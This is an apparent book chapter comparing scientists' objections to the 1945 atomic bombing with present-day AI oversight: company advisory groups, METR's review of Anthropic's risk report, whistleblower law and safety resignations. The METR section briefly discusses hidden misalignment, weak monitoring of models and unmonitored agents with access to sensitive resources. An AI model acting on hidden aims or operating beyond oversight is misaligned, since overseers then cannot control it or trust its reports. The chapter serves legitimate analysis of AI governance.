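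The panel had also replied to a different argument from the one Franck's group made. Franck's group wanted a demonstration because they thought it would help to bring about an agreement after the war. The panel dismissed the idea on the grounds that a demonstration would not end the war, but it could have failed to do that and still helped to bring about an agreement. The panel mentioned the fear about future negotiations, so the Interim Committee was partly aware of it. But the panel left out the pessimists' case for delay and the request that the highest leaders weigh the matter themselves. On 21 June the committee accepted the panel's answer and repeated its advice to bomb Japan without warning.

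A copy of the paper got past the War Department's front office. On 26 June Harrison, the committee's deputy chairman, sent Stimson a memorandum that reminded him of the scientists' objections and summarised their basic arguments. The memorandum is in Burr's collection for the National Security Archive. By the time Harrison wrote it, the committee had already received the panel's answer and reaffirmed its advice. There is no sign that the paper reached Truman.

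The Franck Report's argument got no further than the Scientific Panel. The aide's lie on 12 June delayed it and denied Franck a hearing, but officials still had the paper and could have discussed it on its merits. After 16 June they had a statement from the project's most eminent scientists that a demonstration would not work, so they had no need to ask why Franck's group had wanted one. A meeting with Stimson might not have changed the result, since he had already accepted the arguments against a demonstration at lunch on 31 May. But he shared the scientists' concern about the world after the war, so he had more reason to listen than anyone else they could reach.

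### Bard's memorandum

Bard, the Navy's member, made the only formal dissent from within the Interim Committee. He had gone along with its advice of 1 June, but on 27 June, six days after the committee met again, he wrote a memorandum saying he had long felt that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. His main stated reason was the position of the United States as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play.

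Bard also thought the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China to explain Russia's intentions, give some information about the bomb, and pass on whatever assurances the president wished to make about the emperor. Grew had pressed for a promise on the emperor, and McCloy had proposed a warning about the bomb. Bard combined these ideas in a single plan, which neither the State Department nor the Interim Committee had done.

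Bard's most original point was that nobody in the country could judge the chances of success with much confidence, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out." The panel had admitted similar ignorance on 16 June but left the plan as it was. Bard concluded that the government should make an attempt because it had little to lose and the stakes were enormous. He understated the risk, since a meeting in China could have looked like weakness, and the codebreakers' evidence suggests that Tokyo had not agreed on terms to discuss. But his response to uncertainty was better than the panel's because it would have produced information before the bombing.

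Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June, and Bard left office at the end of the month. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also put his case to Truman, who replied that he had already looked into the question of a warning. Bernstein points out that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. If Bernstein is right, the committee's one written dissent went no further than Stimson, its chairman, and the same may be true of the Franck Report's argument.

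### Would a demonstration have worked?

Most objections to a demonstration at the time assumed that the bomb would explode in Japan, where the Japanese could shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war to the site if they knew its location. The Franck Report proposed a barren island with foreign observers, where the Japanese could not easily do either. The objections that later became best known therefore had little force against its proposal.

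The possibility of a dud mattered more, because a failure in front of invited observers might have encouraged Japan to fight on. The Trinity test on 16 July reduced that worry, so a demonstration after it would have been much less risky than one planned in June. It would still have used up a scarce weapon. Groves's April schedule had implosion bombs arriving every ten days, so the delay would have been roughly ten days, plus the time to assemble the observers. Marshall evidently thought inviting foreign observers was practicable, since he had wanted some at Trinity.

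The panel was probably right that a demonstration would not have ended the war. The Japanese government did not offer to surrender until 10 August, four days after Hiroshima, and by then the Soviet Union had attacked and the second bomb had been dropped. If destroying a city did not bring about surrender by itself, an explosion on an empty island is unlikely to have done so. Franck's group had similarly doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will.

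The Franck Report underestimated how strong the bombs would be. It forecast that in ten years a bomb containing 20 kilograms of active material, with 6 per cent used up in the explosion, might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Five weeks later, Groves estimated the Trinity explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons. The project limited contact between its sites for secrecy, and the Chicago scientists seem not to have known how far the weapon designers had got. The mistake made a surprise attack look less useful than it was, and helps to explain why officials at Los Alamos were not persuaded.

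The forecast of an arms race was much better. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in 1946, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But it is doubtful that a demonstration would have changed this. Soviet spies at Los Alamos had already told Moscow about the bomb, so Stalin had reasons for mistrust before any city was destroyed. The spying also undermines the case for delay, which assumed that rivals would have to guess. Compton's forecast was also right in one sense. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the memory of Hiroshima may be part of the reason.

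Neither side had the stronger case on every point. A demonstration would probably not have ended the war, and its postwar benefits were uncertain, which is a reasonable case for rejecting Franck's proposal. Nobody with power made that case in 1945, because they considered only whether a demonstration would defeat Japan.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Frontier AI companies have their own scientific advisers, and some specify in writing how much power those advisers have. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risks. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

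The group's advice can carry a good deal of weight, as it did when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Unlike the Scientific Panel, the group has a standing task, so it does not have to wait for an official to ask it a question. But its members cannot stop a release if the chief executive disagrees.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. Someone has to weigh a product's dangers against its benefits, and experts on danger may give the benefits too little weight. An executive who signs a decision is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. Stimson was similarly free to reject the Scientific Panel's advice. But an AI company's chief executive also answers for its revenue and competitive position, and outsiders cannot easily tell which consideration prevailed. If leaders overruled the group, the public would learn of it only if someone inside the company disclosed it.

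### The dispute over adult mode

In one recent case, the public did learn that OpenAI's outside advisers had objected. In October 2025 the company set up a council of experts on wellbeing. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* lists members including Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, and Robert Ross, who began his career as a paediatrician. Hours after the company introduced the council, Altman announced on X, without warning his staff, that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults.

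When OpenAI briefed the council on its planned "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They said that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent, and that minors would find ways past the protections. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

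Reported figures supported the members' worry about minors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate would classify about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI employees raised other risks, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

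In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*, also relying on the *Journal*, instead reported that the launch was about a month away, and quoted the company as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time." Six months later there was still no date. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article of 6 September, describes the plan as repeatedly delayed and the old restrictions as still in force.

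The council got the result it wanted, at least for a time, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. OpenAI named other reasons first, and it also faced pressure from its own staff and problems with its age checks. The company never accepted the council's view. It said that the mode was still coming, and told the *Journal* that it believed in "treating adults like adults". That is a judgement about values, on which psychologists have no special authority. Altman had made the same point when he wrote that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police". But the council's central warnings concerned dependency and children, which its members study. OpenAI had asked them about both only after Altman had publicly promised the product.

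The council got a better hearing than Franck's group did. Council members spoke directly to the company, and their opposition became news within weeks. They were also lucky that the age checks failed, which gave the company its own reason to wait. If the checks had worked, the company's decision would have been a clearer test of whether the advice mattered.

### METR and Anthropic's risk report

The council and the Safety Advisory Group each advise the company that chose their members. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an outside non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, published two reviews of a risk report in which Anthropic had assessed its own models as of 15 July.

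The report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), models that automate AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report in February. *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on the claims that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that the misalignment the company knows about should do little harm. It also claims that severe misalignment running unnoticed through a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that if it exists, the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that its own use of its models carries more misalignment risk than its customers' use.

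The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), appeared on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities, and much less to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

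A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. This verdict is more troubling than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance no longer holds once the company builds a more capable one.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the underlying data. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published text led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published version also contains some evidence on this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* takes several incidents from it, including one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored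 them. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter any conclusion.

METR had much better access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could say publicly whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July.

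Greater access may have helped METR reach that less comfortable finding, but the two reviews covered different parts of the report and do not show that it did. The finding matters in practice because Anthropic sets the threshold and had revised it since its previous report. A company that sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it needs an outside reviewer who can check both decisions.

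Anthropic is free to decide how to respond. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised it for giving up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and for adopting a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei welcomed scrutiny of his company in a public reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

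METR's reviews also came late. The Franck Report reached the War Department almost eight weeks before Hiroshima, when officials could still have acted on it. METR published its conclusions more than three months after the date they described, and Anthropic's staff had already been using the models they covered.

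## The Szilard petitions and dissent by staff

Franck's group and Bard sent their objections to officials who were already advising on the bomb. Leo Szilard had signed the Franck Report, and in the spring of 1945 he had taken his own memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to show it to Truman. In July he tried to bypass the advisers by writing a petition to the president and asking scientists across the Manhattan Project to sign it.

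Szilard did not expect his petition to change the outcome. He told his colleagues that "however small the chance" of influencing events, it mattered that many scientists should go on record against the bomb on moral grounds (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). Many of his colleagues, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, although those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting. He thought the project's scientists risked only the "displeasure" of the people in charge.

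That was too optimistic. On the same day Groves wrote to ask Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, for help collecting facts about Szilard. In the letter, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he complained that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security".

### The draft of 3 July and the petition of 17 July

The draft of 3 July, printed as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), describes atomic bombs as "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". Szilard wrote that American aircraft over Japan were already using methods that Americans had condemned when the Germans used them on English cities, and that the bomb would take the world much further in that direction. He ended by asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Earlier in the petition, however, he allowed that the United States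 might have to re-examine its position if it announced its terms publicly and Japan still refused to surrender.

The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July. Szilard cut the passages about ruthlessness and annihilated cities. He warned instead that American cities would be in continuous danger if rival powers acquired such bombs without any control, and he argued that America's lead carried "the obligation of restraint". He now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless detailed terms had been published and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If that happened, he asked Truman to decide himself whether to use it, taking into account the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved".

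Szilard softened the wording of his petition to get more signatures. He recalled in *Reminiscences* that the leading physicists and many of the leading biologists at the Met Lab signed the draft, but hardly any chemists did. When he asked the chemists why, they said the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. It disturbed him that none of them seemed to think killing the men, women and children of a city raised any other issue. Other colleagues said they would sign a milder version, so he wrote one.

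Arthur Compton later claimed that the draft petition had called for outright rejection of the bomb and that Szilard had been forced to rewrite it to approve the bomb's use after a warning. Kirstein (2001) replies in *False Dissenters* that both versions were conditional and only the tone had changed. He is right that neither version asked for an absolute ban, but the closing request changed from asking Truman to refuse to use the bomb for the time being to allowing its use once he had met a condition.

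### Counting the signatures

Published counts of the petition's signers range from about 60 to 155, partly because writers have counted different documents. The draft drew 59 signatures, according to the editors of Szilard's recollections, though he remembered 53. The final version drew 70. Signers used nine copies, with two to fourteen names on each, and Kirstein found all 70 names on a composite list in the National Archives. Szilard gave 67 in letters of 1945, Burr says about 68, and Alperovitz's count of 69 probably leaves out Szilard. A 1998 anthology gives 155, which is close to the total for all the petitions at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

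The list of the 70 who signed the milder text gives their jobs. At least eighteen worked in chemistry, so Szilard did win over some of the people who had not signed the draft. The total rose by only eleven, which suggests that some of the first signers did not sign again. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and James Nickson are on the list. Franck is not, although he had told Szilard that he agreed with the petition.

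### Oak Ridge

Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had signed the petition in Chicago, took it to Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote their own versions. Howard Gest, then a young chemist there, recounts this in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Decades later, he found two Oak Ridge petitions in the National Archives. One, dated 13 July and signed by 18 people, repeated most of Szilard's draft but added that Japan must first receive convincing warnings of "a new weapon". The other, signed by at least 67 people including Gest, asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction".

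| Text | Signers | What should happen before the United States uses the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago draft, 3 July | 59 | No use in the present phase of the war, with a possible rethink if Japan refuses publicly announced terms |
| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | Japan refuses public terms after a convincing warning of a new weapon, and allies share responsibility |
| Oak Ridge, undated | At least 67 | The government describes and demonstrates the bomb and gives Japan time to consider |
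| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | Japan refuses terms that the United States has published in detail |

The Oak Ridge scientists asked for more than Szilard did, since neither of his versions mentions a demonstration or a warning about the bomb. Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating at the site. They considered it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

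Two Oak Ridge chemists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition. They accused Szilard of exposing the project's secrets and said they spoke for people with "sons and daughters in the foxholes". They argued that every new weapon frightened people at first and later became an "everyday implement of war". Parker also wrote to Compton on 16 July that the bomb should help to tame "the present hard-booted Russian ego". Kirstein calls this group small but vocal, which fits the count of two signatures against 85. The two figures add up to the 87 Oak Ridge signers he counts, which may explain why some accounts credit Szilard's petition with 88 names.

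### Los Alamos and Teller's letter

Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the bombs and where it mattered most. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist, to collect signatures. Teller refused in a letter dated 2 July in Oppenheimer's papers and 4 July in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945).

Teller wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that no amount of protest would save the scientists' souls. He had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he doubted he would start protesting. He was not convinced, because he saw no chance of outlawing a single weapon and thought the only hope was to get rid of war. People would accept the need for that only after learning the facts, and he thought "actual combat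 use might even be the best thing" for teaching them. Compton had made much the same argument against the Franck Report.

Teller's "main point" was that scientists had no right to a say in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have built it. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that scientists should work to lift the secrecy. But he expected the secrecy to end when the military situation allowed it, which in practice meant after the bomb had been used, so the people could not have a say in its first use.

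Teller later blamed Oppenheimer, who he said had persuaded him that scientists should not meddle in politics. Oppenheimer certainly discouraged him, although two weeks earlier Oppenheimer had himself signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb. But Teller also sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, takes the letter as an honest account of what Teller thought in 1945 and treats the later story as partly wishful.

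In his memoirs Teller concluded that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. Wellerstein agrees that this was a real omission. The project's scientists spent enormous effort on making the bombs deadlier and none on working out how to use one without killing anyone. The Franck Report and the petitions therefore offered Truman principles and conditions, while the Target Committee could offer a worked-out plan.

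### The Met Lab poll

Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. He wrote to Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, who took the questions to eight section chiefs and asked them to show them to some of their staff. Each person read five options and put the number of the closest one in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
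|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Hold a public experimental demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
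| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels estimated that about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled had voted. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives 150 out of about 250, which is a little lower. The printed date, Thursday 18 July, must be wrong because 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the Trinity test, which would make the date Thursday 12 July.

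People have since combined the options in whichever way suited them. Nichols, the colonel who served as Groves's deputy, added the first two and said that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A 1960 magazine report added the second and third, giving 72 per cent who wanted a demonstration before the bomb was used in combat. *Unexpected Opposition* criticises as manipulated a count that adds the first three to put 87 per cent in favour of use. In *On July 4, 1945*, Greg Mitchell, a critic of the bombing, adds the second, third and fourth and says that more than 80 per cent wanted only a demonstration.

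The meaning of option 2 is disputed because nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". It could mean an attack on a base or on the first of several cities. Compton told Nichols that option 2 matched his own preference, and he had already signed the Scientific Panel's advice in favour of direct military use, so he may well have understood it to include a city. The 69 people who voted for it may not have agreed on what it meant.

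However one reads that option, most of the Met Lab's voters accepted that the United States might bomb Japan in the end, but wanted it to try something else first. Only 23 of the 150 chose the option closest to the actual plan, under which the Air Force was to drop further bombs as they became ready, with no pause for Japan to reconsider. Only 19 opposed any military use during the war.

### From Chicago to a secret file

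Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House because he suspected that officials would hold it until the war was over. Franck and others said they would sign only if it went through the regular channels. Szilard gave way and later regretted it.

- 19 July: Szilard gives Compton six unsigned copies, and a signed one in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorised to open the president's mail.
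- 24 July: Compton sends the petitions and the poll results to Nichols and urges speed.
- 25 July: Nichols sends them to Groves by military police courier. On the same day General Handy signs the order to bomb.
- 1 August: Groves sends them to Stimson's office.
- 6 August: The bomb destroys Hiroshima while Truman is at sea on his way home.

The papers took thirteen days to get from Chicago to the War Department. Compton held them for five days and Groves for seven. Groves had no instruction to wait. Knebel and Bailey reported from the declassified files in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* (1963) that Nichols had urged him to forward the papers to the president "with proper comments". Nichols was not sympathetic to the signers, but he thought that forwarding the papers would help to "control the individual activities of the various scientists" and keep them to official channels. He also told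 Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans.

The petition then went no further than the War Department. Arneson, the Interim Committee's note-taker, explained why in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already considered and settled the use of the bomb, and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. "It was decided" that sending the papers to the White House would serve no useful purpose, especially as the president was abroad. Arneson did not say who decided this. Gest says that Harrison, Stimson's assistant, put the papers in the secret file. Accounts differ on whether Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest dates his return to 30 July, and Kirstein also says he was back.

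None of Arneson's reasons is convincing. The petition was addressed to the president, who was the proper authority. The Scientific Panel had given its advice a month before the petition was finished, and its members disagreed with the petitioners. Truman was away at Potsdam, but the War Department got Groves's report on the Trinity test there within five days of the explosion. Truman never saw the petition because officials who thought the matter closed chose not to send it.

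At least one other objector may have succeeded in reaching Truman. O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, wrote to him that "this thing must not be permitted to exist on earth". Knebel and Bailey believed the letter reached the president, while Kirstein considers this only possible.

### Whether it could have mattered

By 1 August, the order to bomb had been in force for a week. Truman could still have stopped the attack, as he stopped further atomic bombing after Nagasaki, but he would have had only five days to reverse a plan that many people were already carrying out. If Szilard had sent the petition directly on 19 July and it had travelled as fast as Groves's report, it would have reached Potsdam by about 24 July, the day before the order.

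Truman could have answered most of Szilard's petition. To get more signatures, Szilard had made it a condition of using the bomb that the United States first publish its surrender terms and Japan refuse them. Both had happened by 29 July, at least on paper, through the Potsdam Declaration and Japan's rejection of it. Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed, since they did not mention the emperor's future, but his petition did not mention the emperor either. The Oak Ridge petitions would have been harder to answer, because the declaration gave no warning about the bomb and the government had not demonstrated it.

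His other request was for Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities and decide the question personally. The declaration did not meet that request. Had Truman read the petition, he might have thought about it for an hour and let the plan go ahead, but that would have been closer to a decision.

Bernstein thinks the project's momentum was by then too great for a petition to stop, and Gest, who signed one, agrees. The Chicago scientists also had little to bargain with. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, notes that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems by then, which gave its staff time to discuss the future, while Los Alamos was working under intense time pressure. Groves needed the Los Alamos staff to finish the bomb but no longer needed most of the Chicago staff, so the petition circulated where a protest would have disrupted the project least.

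Secrecy also limited how many people could object. Many workers did not know they were making a bomb. At the Met Lab the Army ordered staff to discuss such questions only in twos and threes, though younger scientists held seminars anyway. The authorities also cut off telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

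For years Szilard also failed in his more modest aim of going on record. After Hiroshima he declared the petition declassified and told the White House he meant to publish it. Groves had it classified "Secret" again. An intelligence officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been "dissension" in the project that might have slowed its work. The government did not release the text until 1957 or 1958, depending on the account. Officials also compiled lists of the signers that marked each as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, whose website publishes the petition, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says many signers could not get security clearances after the war.

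### The Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Like the 1945 petitioners, they had information about risks that the public did not. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

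The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism of risks; an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts; a culture that tolerates open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed. The first request came from experience at OpenAI, which until a few weeks earlier had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

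California turned part of this into law. SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates on their response to the person who reported, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A 2019 EU directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. These people can go straight to a public authority, and in some cases to the press, for instance if the authority does not act in time or the danger is imminent.

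Szilard's petition did not allege that anyone was breaking the law, so the European whistleblower protection would probably not have covered him. California's might have, because it covers reports of grave danger even when no law is broken. But it applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would have left out most of the chemists, biologists and technicians who signed with him.

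Staff can get a warning past their superiors much more easily now than in 1945. Szilard's petition could reach Truman only through the general Szilard wanted him to overrule, whereas a protected employee in California can bypass the company and go to the state attorney general. But the attorney general can seek fines and does not decide whether a model is released. A warning to the people who do decide still has to go through internal channels, much as Szilard's did.

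Delay remains a serious obstacle. An executive who receives a report in a quarterly summary may read it after the model is in use. Under the EU directive, an authority normally has three months to respond, longer than the time between the Franck Report and Hiroshima.

Secrecy has weakened the most, though unevenly. No army can classify an employee's letter, and the employees who described their companies' internal debates to Axios in November 2026 reached the public within days. But a company can still keep a model's abilities confidential while it uses the model only internally, so outsiders may hear that staff are alarmed without being able to check why.

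### Resignations in 2026

AI researchers can resign in protest, which hardly anyone did during the war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. According to Kirstein, officials threatened him with arrest if he discussed his reasons, and he told people he was returning to Europe to rejoin his family. His departure could not influence his colleagues because they did not know it was a protest.

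*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly with warnings about risk within a single week in February 2026. In August OpenAI paused some work on an unreleased model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four people who had recently left the company by then: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Axios does not say why any of them left, so the departures cannot all be assumed to be protests.

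Leaving hurts the cause as well as the person. A head of safety systems has seen the test results and can argue against a release before it happens. Someone who has left can speak more freely, but knows less each month about what the company is building. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will agree more easily, and an outsider might mistake their agreement for evidence that the danger has passed. Szilard could collect 70 signatures at the Met Lab because he had stayed there.

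The threat of leaving may have more effect than leaving itself. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. He was judging from outside, and OpenAI gave the model's possible cyber abilities as its reason. But if he is right, the company's leaders had to take their staff's objections into account because they needed those people to build the next model. The Chicago scientists lacked that leverage in July 1945, when their part of the work was nearly done.

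The frontier AI companies have also adopted some of the objectors' language in a milder form. By August they had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios describes "pacing" as the more anodyne term they had all settled on. Szilard softened his own wording to win over his colleagues, whereas here the companies chose the softer word. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped developing new models.

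## Money, deadlines and rivals

The scientists who objected in 1945 wanted the government to hold back a weapon that it had already paid for, wanted by a certain date, and had started building for fear of an enemy. Hardly anyone gave money, deadlines or rivals as a reason to destroy a city, but these pressures had already made any pause look wasteful, late or dangerous. AI companies work under similar pressures, and two have put in writing how they may loosen their own safety rules in response to a rival's behaviour.

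### Two billion dollars without a debate

On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project's full-scale plants. The plan itemised half a billion dollars of spending, and the Department of Energy puts the eventual cost at more than two billion. Congress voted the money without an open debate, and few members knew what it was for.

On 25 February 1945, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the money for the atomic bomb project came from the Army's Corps of Engineers and the "Expediting Production" budget line. When the War Department needed more, he and Marshall told a House subcommittee, in closed sessions and off the record, that a secret project accounted for the large sums.

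By then 120,000 people worked on the project, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee that investigated war spending, chaired by Harry Truman, had once decided to inspect the plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project made its plutonium. The War Department refused to let it in.

Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He had demanded a visit in 1944, and Patterson had talked him out of it. In February 1945 the department asked a second subcommittee to let it move more money into the project. The department said it had spent 1.2 billion dollars but declined to answer several questions, and the members did not object. Engel was furious. On 24 February he told Patterson and Groves that he would demand an investigation unless he found out more. Patterson replied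 that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". The breakdown would let Engel check whether a road had cost too much, but not whether the country needed the project.

Six days later Byrnes, who was then running the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation and criticism if it failed. He wrote that even eminent scientists might carry on with a project because they could not bear to admit that it had failed, and he suggested that a few outside scientists review it. Stimson discussed a similar proposal at his last meeting with Roosevelt, on 15 March, and called it "rather a jittery and nervous memorandum". He responded to it by giving the president a list of the scientists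 already on the project, including four Nobel laureates. His published account does not name the critic, but the proposal matches Byrnes's.

Byrnes wanted to know whether the bomb would work but did not ask whether the country should use it. By late May he had changed his mind about the project and was citing its cost as an argument for it. Szilard recalled Byrnes asking him how Congress would fund atomic research if the government had no results to show for what it had already spent. The Franck Report tried to answer that objection two weeks later. Szilard disliked Byrnes and told the story years afterwards, but it is the most direct evidence that someone close to Truman connected the cost of the bomb with showing what it could do.

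### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a course of action because one has already put in so much. In 1976 Barry Staw published an experiment on it, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half of them chose which division should get the first 10 million dollars, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told each student how the chosen division had done since and gave them another 20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division the most, about 13 million on average. Students who had inherited a bad choice gave it much less.

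Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people spend more to prove they were right the first time. Economists call money that cannot be recovered a sunk cost, and they advise ignoring it because it is gone whatever happens next.

The Manhattan Project fits this only in part. Groves and his colleagues had staked their reputations on the bomb, as Groves reminded Patterson in March 1945. Patterson's aide Jack Madigan reportedly joked that if the bomb worked nobody would investigate anything, and if it failed nobody would investigate anything else. The scientists felt the pressure too. Groves said in an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project that academic researchers had never before had to think that somebody would lose a great deal of money if they failed.

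But the bomb, unlike the failing division in Staw's experiment, was about to succeed. A leader who ignored every dollar already spent could still have chosen to finish it if he thought it would shorten the war. Some of the money was also still unspent when the original reason for the project disappeared. By Groves's figures of April 1945, the project would spend about 460 million dollars between April and June, nearly a quarter of its total through June. He proposed this spending in the same memorandum in which he dismissed the possibility of a German bomb.

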